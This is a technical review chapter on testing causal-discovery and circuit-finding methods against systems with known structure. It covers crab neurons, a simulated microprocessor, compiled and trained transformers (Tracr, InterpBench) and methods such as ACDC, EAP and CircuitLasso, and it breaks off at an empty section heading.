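Kispersky and his co-workers recorded neurons directly, which avoided the problems of blood flow and badly drawn regions. They studied the pyloric network of the crab *Cancer borealis*, a small circuit that moves parts of the stomach. Its main neurons fire in a repeating order: PD, then LP, then PY. Earlier experiments had established how these neurons are connected, and no connection runs from PY to PD.

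In recordings from four animals, Granger causality correctly found links from PD to LP and from LP to PY. It also wrongly found a link from PY to PD in all four. The PD neurons belong to a group that generates its own rhythm, so they fire at a predictable time after PY even though PY doesn't make them fire. Recent PY activity therefore helps to predict when PD will fire.

The analysis used the previous 400 milliseconds of activity, about 40% of a cycle. If it had used a whole cycle, PD's own past would have predicted its next burst very well, and the false link might have disappeared. But the same would have been true of the other neurons, so Granger causality might have missed the real links.

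To test this explanation, Kispersky and colleagues simulated three neurons with the same connections but irregular firing. The false link disappeared (G was 0.001, with a p-value of 0.33). They then examined 84 simulations of the rhythmic circuit (12 networks at seven temperatures each). The false link was stronger on average in simulations with a normal rhythm (0.22) than in those with an abnormal one (0.15). For the real connections, G had no clear relationship with connection strength, which explained at most 5% of the variation in G. They suggest this is because a neuron's response depends on its own properties as well as on the strength of its input, and G combines the two.

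In *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, Srinivasan and Stevens (2011) interpret the crab results more broadly. An animal's circuits have to keep working when some of their parts change or fail, so their overall pattern of activity often doesn't depend on any one connection. Their example is a network that controls breathing in mammals, whose output stays the same until a critical number of neurons have been removed. If many different wirings can produce the same activity, a method that uses only the activity may infer a connection that the circuit doesn't have. They expect this problem to be worse in vertebrates, which rely on redundant neurons.

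This is plausible, but the crab experiments don't test it directly. Kispersky and his co-workers compared regular with irregular firing, not robust circuits with fragile ones. Their results are stronger evidence that rhythms can cause errors in Granger causality analysis than that robustness can.

### A version of PC for neurons

In *Neuro-PC*, Biswas and Shlizerman (2020) adapted PC, a method based on independence tests, to recordings of neurons. They tested their version, ordinary PC and Granger causality on six simulated networks of 4 to 13 neurons. Neuro-PC treats each neuron's activity at successive times as separate variables, so an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one can represent an effect over time. It runs PC on many randomly chosen stretches of the recording and keeps the arrows that appear in at least half of them. It then repeats the analysis with each neuron left out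 in turn, to look for arrows it may have missed.

Ordinary PC typically returned many false edges. Neuro-PC was more accurate than ordinary PC by over 20% on all six networks, and it beat Granger causality by a similar margin on five. Accuracy is the share of ordered pairs of neurons for which the method correctly determined whether the first affects the second, directly or indirectly. This measure inflates the score of any method that returns few edges. In the largest network, only 12 of the 156 pairs have an effect, so a graph with no edges would be about 92% accurate.

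The networks also suit PC because they have no loops, every neuron is recorded, and each neuron receives its own independent random input, so there are no hidden common causes. In four of the six, all the arrows point into a single neuron, which is the pattern that independence tests can orient. The crab's circuit is just as small, but some of its neurons inhibit each other, so success on these networks is weak evidence that Neuro-PC would recover the crab's circuit.

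### A chip running three video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a processor that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, which was found in early home computers and game consoles. The chip has 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied, and the simulation gives the state of each one at every moment. They recorded the simulated chip as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

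The Granger analysis used the switching of transistors averaged within each of five areas of the chip, much as a brain scan averages the activity of many neurons. Two areas belonged to the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals. The others contained registers (small stores for numbers), the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic) and the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero.

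Conditional Granger causality correctly identified that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. It also indicated communication between the two parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong, although they work independently. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording judged these results from their knowledge of the chip and did not calculate an overall score. Missing the accumulator's influence might be a less serious error than it seems, since a game can make little use of a connection while it starts up.

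Even a perfect graph of these five areas would leave out most of what the chip does. If an eight-bit register holds 0, changing it to 1 flips one bit, and so does changing it to 128. The average amount of switching would be almost the same in both cases, but the program depends on the difference between 1 and 128.

Recording single transistors avoids this averaging. Jonas and Kording could also intervene on transistors in the simulation. They forced one at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first image of each game.

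| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Donkey Kong can't start without some of the 186 transistors, while the other two games can. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that only Donkey Kong happens to need during start-up, so calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. A different set of games would probably have produced a different list. The interventions correctly identified cause and effect, but a single transistor is too small a part to have a function that concerns a whole game.

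The chip computes with registers, adders and instructions. The areas in the Granger analysis are too coarse to show what these units do, and single transistors are too fine. Researchers can therefore misread even a fully known system if the variables they record are not the units in which it computes. The wrongly drawn brain regions in the Oxford simulations are a simpler case of the same problem. In the crab's circuit, the researchers recorded the right units, and the rhythm caused the method's errors instead.

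Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from a processor to a brain, since a brain is noisier, slower and far more parallel. They also used each method in a fairly standard way. Some methods found real features of the chip. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, for example, some patterns closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording suggest that experiments would reveal more if the chip repeated a single operation, because researchers could then link a damaged transistor to that operation instead of to a whole game. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also help, because researchers could then look for one.

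## Neural networks built to contain a known circuit

Jonas and Kording could tell when a method was wrong about the processor they studied, because engineers had designed it and knew what each part did. Training sets the weights of an ordinary neural network, so nobody designs what each part does. Some researchers have therefore built small networks around a circuit they chose in advance. Interpretability methods can be checked against that circuit, as causal-discovery methods are checked against simulated DAGs.

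### Compiling a program into a transformer

The most direct approach is to write the weights by hand, or have a program write them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. For each position, a select-aggregate operation selects a set of positions and averages a value over them, as an attention head does.

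One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It has two steps:

1. is_x = 1 if the token is "x", and 0 otherwise
2. fraction = the average of is_x over this position and all earlier ones

Tracr represents the program as a graph with a node for each operation and works out which values each operation can produce. It translates each node into an MLP or an attention head and arranges these in layers so that each component runs after those it depends on. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the running total that the layers read from and add to, then writes out the weights.

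For this program, the running total at each position has 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds the fraction. Here is what happens to the sequence x, a, c, x:

| Component | What it does | Values at the four positions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | Nothing | – |
| MLP, layer 1 | Writes is_x | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention, layer 2 | Averages is_x so far | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
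| MLP, layer 2 | Nothing | – |

The true circuit runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the second attention layer, then to the output. The other two components are idle and are there only because every layer must have both attention and an MLP.

Such networks are not a realistic test. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the networks' weights and activations are zero. The networks also lack superposition, in which a network stores several features in the same dimensions. A method could find the circuit above just by looking for components with nonzero weights, but this would not work in a trained network. Sorting by variance exploits a similar artifact in simulated DAGs.

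Lindner and colleagues also compressed the running total into fewer dimensions, so that variables had to share them. The activations became less tidy, but components that did nothing before compression still did nothing.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues used compiled networks as templates and trained new networks to work the same way. Their procedure relies on interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that uses values from a second real input. The network runs on the first input, called the base, and the replacement values come from the second, called the source.

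In this example, the base is x, a, c, x and the source is a, a, c, x. If we replace the first MLP's output on the base with its output on the source, is_x becomes 0, 0, 0, 1 and the fractions become 0, 0, 0, 1/4. Any network that follows the same circuit should give these fractions after the same replacement.

An earlier procedure, interchange intervention training, turns this requirement into a training target. The researchers decide which component of the new network should match each component of the template. They then make the same replacement in both networks and penalise any difference:

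interchange loss = Σ Loss(template's output after replacing V, new network's output after replacing V's match)

The sum runs over pairs of base and source inputs, and V is a component of the template.

This leaves a loophole, which Gupta and colleagues illustrate with a network that has to compute 3x + 2. Suppose component A is meant to hold 3x, while B and C are meant to be outside the circuit. Training could produce A = 3x, B = x and C = −x, with an output of A + B + C + 2. The output is always correct, and replacing A with its value from a source input s gives 3s + 2, which is also correct. But replacing only B with its value from s gives 2x + s + 2, so B affects the output despite being meant to be outside the circuit.

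Strict interchange intervention training closes the loophole by also replacing components outside the circuit, and penalising any change in the answer:

strictness loss = Σ Loss(correct output for the base, new network's output after replacing an outside component)

In the example, this loss is above zero whenever s differs from x. The outside components can still add a constant, because replacing a constant with itself changes nothing. A third loss trains the network to give correct answers when there is no intervention.

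In the original version, training replaced only one component outside the circuit at a time. A network could then learn backup behaviour, in which other outside components become active and help produce the answer. To discourage this in later networks, Gupta and colleagues gave every outside component a 50% chance of being replaced in each run, so several could be replaced at once.

They compared methods on 16 main networks, each trained until both kinds of replacement gave the expected answer every time on validation data. Most took between one and eight hours on a single graphics card, although a similar network for *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, took 70 hours. InterpBench now has 86 networks. Its paper counts 85 based on RASP programs, of which GPT-4 wrote 26 and an existing collection called TracrBench supplied 59. The programs do things like reversing a sequence or flagging spam keywords.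 The remaining network performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". (Two papers from 2026 count 84 program-based networks and two for IOI.)

### How realistic the networks are, and how true their circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary ones trained on the same tasks without a prescribed circuit. For the program that computes the fraction of x's, they measured the KL divergence between the weight distribution of one MLP and an ordinary network's. The divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the InterpBench network.

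The researchers also ran a circuit-search method, ACDC, at many settings and measured each network's accuracy after removing the components ACDC rejected. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with an ordinary network's accuracy was 0.80 for InterpBench networks and 0.57 for compiled ones. Networks trained without the strictness loss were slightly closer to ordinary ones, at 0.86, but the researchers consider this difference too small to support a claim. In all these comparisons, the ordinary network was itself tiny and did only one task, so the results are not evidence that InterpBench networks resemble language models.

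Whether the networks appear to use their assigned circuits depends partly on the test. When the researchers took one component outside the circuit at a time and replaced its value with its value from another input, or with its average, the answers almost never changed. Setting these components to zero gave different results, and in one network it changed 75% of the answers for the median component. The labelled circuit could be incomplete, or the answers could have changed because zero is a value the rest of the network never otherwise encounters, which is why many researchers distrust this kind of intervention.

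A harder test replaces all the components outside the circuit at once. When they were replaced with their average values, the 14 main classification networks were right 86% of the time on average (range 63% to 100%). The network that computes the fraction of x's did much worse. None of its answers were within 0.05 of the correct value, and 84% were within 0.25, which is a large error for a number between 0 and 1. By this measure, some of the known circuits have poor faithfulness. A method that looks for the subgraph that best preserves behaviour might therefore return something other than the labelled circuit and still be working correctly.

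The labels are also less certain for connections than for components, because the training procedure intervenes only on whole components. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) converted InterpBench's circuits into subgraphs that reproduce exactly what each of their components computes. The largest circuit grew from the 30 connections listed in the benchmark to 587, and another grew from 10 to 176. The conversion keeps all of a component's outgoing connections, so many of the extra ones may not matter for the task. Still, when a method returns a connection that isn't on the benchmark's list, the network may be using it.

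### Three ways to search for a circuit

Unlike most causal-discovery methods, the methods in this section can intervene on the network, so they don't have to infer everything from recorded activations.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It begins with the whole network and works backwards from the output:

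1. Take the next component and one of the edges leading into it.
2. Replace the value that the edge carries with its value from a "corrupted" input, on which the network doesn't show the behaviour.
3. Measure how much further the predictions move from those of the whole network.
4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for every edge into every component.

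A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The procedure is slow in large networks because it tests edges one after another, and each test depends on which edges it has already removed.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes as the value on the edge changes:

estimated effect = (corrupted value − original value) × gradient at the original value

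When an edge carries a vector, the formula multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The number of runs doesn't grow with the number of edges, but the estimate assumes that the output changes linearly.

Suppose an edge carries the value a, and the output measure is 0 when a is below 1 and a − 1 otherwise. If a is 0 on the original input and 3 on the corrupted one, the true effect is 2. The gradient at 0 is 0, so EAP estimates no effect. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.3 to 3, the gradient is 1 at seven points and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1.

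Redundancy can mislead all three methods. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and the next component needs only one of them. ACDC tests the first edge, finds no change and removes it. The second edge now carries the signal alone, so ACDC keeps it. The method has missed half of the mechanism, and the order of testing decides which half. EAP may score both edges near zero, because neither matters while the other is intact. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, express the problem as an interaction between two edges:

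interaction = effect of replacing both − effect of replacing the first − effect of replacing the second

If replacing either edge alone has no effect but replacing both changes the output by 1, the interaction is 1. No score based on replacing one edge at a time can detect it. Causal-discovery methods miss real causes in a similar way when a distribution violates faithfulness.

### How well the methods recover known circuits

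The first results on compiled networks came in 2023, when Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two of them, including one that computes the fraction of x's. ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted inputs, but recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced them with zeros. A likely reason is that some connections carry the same information on every input, such as a token's position. Swapping inputs leaves such a connection unchanged, while setting it to zero breaks the calculation. The researchers still preferred corrupted inputs for ordinary networks, because zeros can push activations outside their normal range.

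In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components or edges to keep. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve for edges in the 16 main networks. ACDC was clearly better than EAP. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen EAP score about 91% of the time. The figure was 56% against EAP-IG, and that difference was not statistically significant. ACDC also beat the component-level version of Subnetwork Probing, although an earlier comparison on a few hand-analysed circuits hadn't shown either to be better.

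Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every replacement gave the right answer. The small gradients could explain EAP's poor results. If so, the ranking partly reflects the training procedure, which made the circuits harder for gradient-based methods to find.

Tan and colleagues reran these methods in 2026 on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. They also tested their own method, Graph Circuit Learning, which learns from other networks with known circuits. The table shows medians. For precision and recall, each method could return no more edges than the true circuit has.

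| Method | Area under ROC curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Every method missed over 40% of the true edges in the median case, despite areas close to 1. This is possible because the circuits are sparse. The median circuit contains 5.7% of the edges, so random guesses would have a precision of about 0.06. Suppose a network has 260 edges and 15 are in the circuit. An area of 0.979 means that, on average, about five of the 245 false edges outrank each true one, which is enough to push many true edges out of the top 15.

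The methods' ranking also depends on how Tan and colleagues draw the ROC curve. The table uses every possible cut-off, while their main evaluation uses ten fixed circuit sizes. In the main evaluation, EAP-IG had the highest median and Graph Circuit Learning moved ahead of ACDC. Differences of a few hundredths in the area under the curve are therefore weak grounds for choosing a method.

A method can also preserve a network's behaviour better than another method does, yet find the circuit less accurately. One measure of lost behaviour, averaged over circuit sizes, was 0.047 for the edge-level version of Subnetwork Probing, close to ACDC's 0.043 and much lower than EAP's 0.168. But Subnetwork Probing was less accurate at recovering the known circuits, with a median area under the ROC curve of 0.855, well below EAP's 0.960. A researcher who didn't know the circuits would have had reason to prefer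 Subnetwork Probing to EAP.

### Learning to find circuits from examples

Graph Circuit Learning resembles pretrained causal-discovery models such as FoundCause. It uses a graph neural network that receives, for every edge, the activations on an original and a corrupted input, the gradients, and the values that travel along the edge. The network passes information between neighbouring edges, then outputs the probability that each edge is in the circuit. This exchange could in principle help with redundant edges. In the main evaluation, removing it lowered the median area from 0.946 to 0.926.

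Training such a method requires many different circuits, but many of InterpBench's 86 networks share the same ones. Tan and colleagues left out the two IOI networks and found that 48 of the other 84 had the same circuit as one of eight networks they kept. For example, a program that squares each number and one that cubes each number can both compile to a single MLP. The researchers tried to add 30 more networks using programs from TracrBench, but 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program didn't compile within the time limit. The remaining eight brought the total to 92. After removing duplicates and a few others, the researchers had 25 networks for training and 16 for testing.

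The researchers took unusual care to keep similar networks from appearing in both the training and test sets. They checked for matching programs, behaviour and circuit shapes, and kept all related networks in the same set. By these checks, the 25 training networks form only seven groups, so it is impressive that the method performed nearly as well as the others on new circuits. But the test networks come from the same compiler and training procedure as the training networks, so the results are not evidence that the method would work on an ordinary language model.

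### Testing explanations of the components

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built AgenticInterpBench to test explanations of what a circuit does, which a list of its edges doesn't provide. They labelled all 163 circuit components in InterpBench's 84 program-based networks by tracing each back to the original program, giving it a short description and one of five tags. In the network that computes the fraction of x's, the MLP is tagged "indicator" because it detects a condition, and the attention head is tagged "aggregator".

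An AI agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues' own system, HyVE, examines each component, proposes what the component does, then writes and runs code to test the proposal with an intervention. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade is the final score.

The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. They then tested three of those models on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

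| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Description score | Correct task | Llama roles correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | Not tested |

The tags are fairly easy to guess, since answering "mapper" every time would be right for 44% of components. An agent can also work out the task without studying the network. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, the same information for 31 circuits. It intervened on only 15 of the networks and never loaded four of them, yet it identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same language model. HyVE did better on individual components, so the component scores are better evidence of whether an agent has understood the mechanism.

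Gemini identified the most tasks on the benchmark but did worst on Llama-3-8B. It often treated signals that correlated with the answer as causes of it. The Llama circuit included components that looked important but had little causal effect, whereas the benchmark's circuits contain only components that the training procedure made important. An agent that assumes every component matters therefore loses little on the benchmark. Ten components from one circuit are too few for a reliable ranking, and Khan and colleagues had to work out the reference roles themselves. But the reversal clearly illustrates that the built networks didn't test whether an agent can recognize components that only look important.

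### The builders' choices

Like simulated DAGs, built networks cover only the structures the experimenter chooses. The circuits in AgenticInterpBench have fewer than two components on average, and the largest has ten. They implement only programs that people or GPT-4 wrote in RASP and that the training procedure could reproduce. If the programs behind the 21 failed networks tend to have more complicated circuits, the benchmark leaves out the cases where a search method is most likely to struggle.

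Training towards a circuit can also make it unusually easy to find. The strictness loss pushes the effect of components outside the circuit towards zero, using the same kind of intervention as ACDC. In Gupta and colleagues' measurements, every component in the circuit changed more answers when replaced alone than any component outside it, in 15 of the 16 main networks. Sorting components by this effect could therefore identify the right ones. This would be a useful control for InterpBench, as sorting by variance is for simulated DAGs. It wouldn't find the edges, but a method that couldn't beat it at finding components would have shown little skill.

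The difference between components inside and outside the circuit is much smaller in an ordinary network. Researchers had identified an IOI circuit by hand in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Replacing a component in that circuit changed 2.8% of answers on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, and some outside components had larger effects than some inside. In InterpBench's IOI network, the median for components in the circuit was 99%, and no outside component exceeded 0.1%. The GPT-2 circuit may be missing some components, which would make the difference look smaller, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap between the two networks.

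Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a minimum standard and argue that a method that fails on such small networks won't work on large ones. This is reasonable for a method like ACDC, which should benefit from the clean separation, but less convincing for EAP, which may have done badly because the gradients were unusually small. Success is even harder to interpret because each network does only one task, so a method never has to separate one circuit from many others that share the same components. The networks also have too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes continuing concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers.

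Built networks allow controlled experiments that ordinary ones don't. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) used strict interchange training to produce different networks from the same program, with two to six layers and two to eight attention heads. If a search method succeeded on some of these networks and failed on others, the program couldn't be the reason. Researchers could also vary the weight of the strictness loss. If a method's scores fell as that weight fell, while the networks still followed their circuits, the original scores would have depended partly on how sharply training had separated the circuit from the rest of the network.

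## Learning a network's causal graph from recorded activations alone

Many causal-discovery methods, unlike ACDC and EAP, need only recorded activations. A network built around a known circuit can supply both the activations and a graph to score against, so it can directly test whether these methods work outside simulated DAGs. But recorded activations differ from most data in ways that undermine the methods' usual guarantees.

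### A known order and no noise

Engineers know the order in which a network computes, so every arrow in its causal graph must run from an earlier component to a later one. Knowing the arrows' directions removes much of the difference between the methods seen on simulated data. Given the order rain (X), river (Y), cellar (Z), PC, GES, LiNGAM and NOTEARS would all return X→Y→Z. Their ranking would then depend only on how well they identify which pairs of variables have an edge.

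The prompt also determines every activation, with no independent noise, so it is a common cause of all the components. Leaving it out of the data violates causal sufficiency, the assumption that every common cause is measured. If researchers include it, any two components are independent given the prompt, however the network is wired, and a method based on independence tests could delete every edge between components.

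Redundancy can make it hard to tell which component drives an output, even when the prompt is left out. Suppose components A and B always carry the same value, and the output O copies A and does not depend on B. All three are then identical in the recordings. A regression O = aA + bB fits perfectly whenever a + b = 1. Adding an L1 penalty doesn't single out the correct solution, a = 1 and b = 0, because |a| + |b| is also 1 for every other perfect fit in which neither coefficient is negative.

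Independence tests do no better. Conditioning on any one of the three variables fixes the other two, so a perfect test would find every pair independent given the third. PC-stable would delete all three edges, while the original PC would keep one, depending on the order of the tests. Partial correlations would be undefined, because calculating them would mean dividing zero by zero. More recordings wouldn't help, but two interventions would, because replacing A with its value from another prompt changes the output and replacing B does not.

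Near copies are less serious, because samples take little time to collect. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.99, and A accounts for half the variance of the output O. Fisher's test at the 1% level would need about 340 samples to detect the edge from A to O given B.

Philosophers of science have discussed a similar problem. In *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution*, Casini and Baumgartner (2020) criticise a proposal to use PC to find a mechanism's parts by treating them as deterministic direct causes. They argue that mechanistic systems widely violate PC's assumptions, and a neural network seems to be a clear case.

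### Components that take over for one another

Interventions can tell A from B, but they can also miss a component that matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with about 7 billion parameters as it completed factual prompts, such as which sport a named person plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how far the model's score for its original answer fell.

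The direct effect of removing a component is the change in the score when every other component keeps its original value. The total effect also includes the responses of later layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more. Some late MLP layers normally lower the leading answer's score, and they lowered it less after a removal. These responses were strongest for the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the loss. A middle layer that directly added 10 points to the answer's score would therefore appear to add only about 3 if judged by its total effect.

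Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a small equation. Let u be the input, and let x be a component that normally equals u. The output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where the backup f is 0 if x = u, and u otherwise. Setting x to 0 switches the backup on, so the output is still u. The intervention finds no effect, although x produces the output in the intact network. Recordings have the opposite weakness. The backup is always 0 in normal operation, so it never varies, and no method could find its arrow to y. A researcher could find both by disabling x and then recording what the backup does.

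Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, treats such redundancy as a general problem with defining a cause by what would have happened without it. He also points out that P can affect Q, and Q can affect R, without P affecting R. For example, suppose changing P moves Q from 1 to 2, and R is on whenever Q is above 0. Setting Q to 0 turns R off, but changing P has no effect on R. So even when every arrow along a path has been confirmed individually, changing the first node may not affect the last.

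### CircuitLasso

The closest thing to a direct test of causal discovery on a known circuit is CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) present in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. It uses the same kind of objective as NOTEARS. If H is the table of activations, with a row for each recorded number and a column for each prompt, it minimises

‖H − AᵀH‖² + λ‖A‖₁

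The entry A[i, j] is the weight of activation i in predicting activation j. Yin and colleagues constrain A in advance so that each part of the network can be predicted only from parts that run earlier, with attention before the MLP in every layer. This rules out cycles and splits the problem into separate penalised regressions. The method is in effect sortnregress, but it uses the network's own order instead of sorting by variance.

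CircuitLasso was compared with two attribution-patching methods, EAP and EAP-IG, on the 16 main InterpBench networks and an indirect object identification (IOI) task. All the methods received the same original and corrupted prompts. CircuitLasso averaged each activation over the tokens in a prompt. The table also shows a version of CircuitLasso with nonlinear equations and, as a baseline, a graph with no edges.

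| Method | SHD, all 17 tasks | SHD, 16 networks | Precision | Recall | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 2.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 16 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | 2.06 | – | – | 60 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 2.19 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 49 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 34 |
| No edges | – | 3.31 | – | 0 | 0 |

(Precision and recall are averages over the 16 networks.)

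Yin and colleagues describe the result as efficiency "at parity of accuracy" but do not claim statistical equivalence. The linear version's average SHD was the same as EAP-IG's on 12 of the 16 networks and slightly higher on the other four. It took a third of the time because it uses one forward pass per prompt, while EAP-IG uses two forward passes and a backward pass. The regression grows with the square of the number of activations, so the speed advantage depends on how many parts of the network a researcher includes and how long the prompts are.

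Parity between the methods is weak evidence that they work well, because none of them does much better than an empty graph. Nine of the 16 circuits have only two edges. EAP-IG found exactly one edge in each of these, while linear CircuitLasso found one edge in seven of them and neither edge in the other two. On three of the larger circuits, linear CircuitLasso made more errors than an empty graph would. The published averages imply an SHD of about 16 for both linear CircuitLasso and EAP-IG on the IOI task, and 12 for plain EAP, which would make the simplest patching method the best on that task.

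Still, a precision of 0.71 is probably far above chance in such sparse circuits. Recordings were therefore nearly as informative as gradients about which components are connected, even though the data violate most of the usual assumptions. This may have been easier because each network does a single task and its training discouraged components outside the circuit from influencing the answer, so there were probably few duplicate or backup components to distort a regression.

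Because the network supplies the order, the experiment doesn't test whether a method can find the direction of an arrow, and CircuitLasso's results aren't evidence that NOTEARS or any similar method could recover the order on its own. Yin and colleagues discuss the finding that NOTEARS can succeed on simulated data by exploiting variances, and correctly reply that this can't happen in their experiment.

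The scale of the activations can also affect which edges the regression keeps. Yin and colleagues rescale the predictors, so a large activation has no advantage as a cause. But if the targets keep their original scale and λ stays the same, components with larger outputs will tend to receive more incoming edges. With one rescaled predictor x and a target y, for example, the regression keeps the edge only if |xᵀy| exceeds a threshold set by λ, and doubling y doubles |xᵀy|.

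### How CircuitLasso treats its assumptions

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues explain that they don't rely on any theorem about recovering the true graph. They accept that the usual assumptions fail:

- **Causal sufficiency:** a transformer's running total carries the output of every earlier layer forward, including layers that the regression leaves out.
- **Independent noise:** the errors in the regression are the difference between a nonlinear calculation and its best linear approximation, so they can depend on the parents.
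- **Linearity:** attention and MLP layers are nonlinear.

They aim instead for a rough map of which components influence which others. They argue that this map is conservative because the penalty removes weak dependences, whether those come from omitted parents or from small real effects.

This argument doesn't cover strong dependences that come from omitted causes. Suppose an early component has the value u + v and a later one has the value u + w, where u, v and w are independent features of the prompt, each with variance 1. Regressing the later component on the earlier one gives a coefficient of ½, so a moderate penalty would keep the edge between them even though the earlier component doesn't affect the later one. False edges were rare on the benchmark, where linear CircuitLasso returned an average of 0.44 per network, but they may be more common in an ordinary language model, which represents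 many features of a prompt at once.

They also argue that a real dependence almost always leaves a nonzero linear coefficient. One exception is an MLP unit that outputs the absolute value of a signal symmetric around zero. The signal determines the output, but the two are uncorrelated. The nonlinear version could find such an edge, but on the benchmark it lowered the average SHD by only 0.3 and took almost four times as long.

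### Arrows between sparse features

Methods that need little compute are attractive mainly because they can handle sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which are too numerous to patch one by one. Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 Small, with 32,768 features in each of 12 layers, and predicted each layer's features from the previous layer's. They used 8,551 sentences, so each regression had almost four times as many possible causes as samples. Without the penalty, many different sets of weights would generally fit the data perfectly.

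Some of the resulting paths are easy to interpret, such as one that follows words ending in "-self" through five layers. Others look like accidents of the data. For example, a feature for hunger or thirst in layer 11 has an arrow to the "-self" feature in layer 12, and Yin and colleagues suggest that the two ideas often appeared in the same sentences. Averaging over tokens makes such arrows more likely, because two features can then be correlated even if they respond to different words.

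They call another path "anti-causal" because it runs from eating to hunger, whereas people usually feel hungry before they eat. This confuses the causal graph of the world with that of the network. Inside the network, a feature for food could help activate one for hunger, and the arrow would then be correct.

These features have no known circuit, so Yin and colleagues measured circuit faithfulness. When they removed features from GPT-2, their circuits did about as well as those from SHIFT, a method that selects features by intervention. This supports their choice of features. Their test of individual arrows is weaker because they removed each arrow from the regression model, not from GPT-2.

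Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared recordings with interventions more directly. They recorded features in GPT-2 Small over 10 million tokens and calculated four measures of association between features in neighbouring layers, including ordinary correlation and how often two features were active together. For pairs with weak, medium and strong associations, they set the earlier feature to zero and measured the average change in the later one.

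The average effect rose with all four measures, but the relationship was weak. The paper concludes that its graph often points to causal relationships but should be read mainly as a graph of correlations.

Part of this mismatch may come from how they measured the effects. A correlation doesn't depend on units, but the size of a change in a feature does, and the features' maximum activations varied widely. In the valley, the correlation between river and cellar is 0.82 whether we measure the cellar in metres or centimetres, but the river's effect on the cellar is 100 times larger in centimetres. Balcells and colleagues note that redundancy could also hide real causes if two "sibling" features can each activate a later one.

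Even a strong link that reflects a real effect may reveal little about the mechanism. Many of the strongest links joined near-identical features, such as a series of panic features across the first six layers. These features are probably just carried forward in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. The arrow between them is correct, but the later layer may not have computed anything new.

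### A high score for a graph that may be wrong

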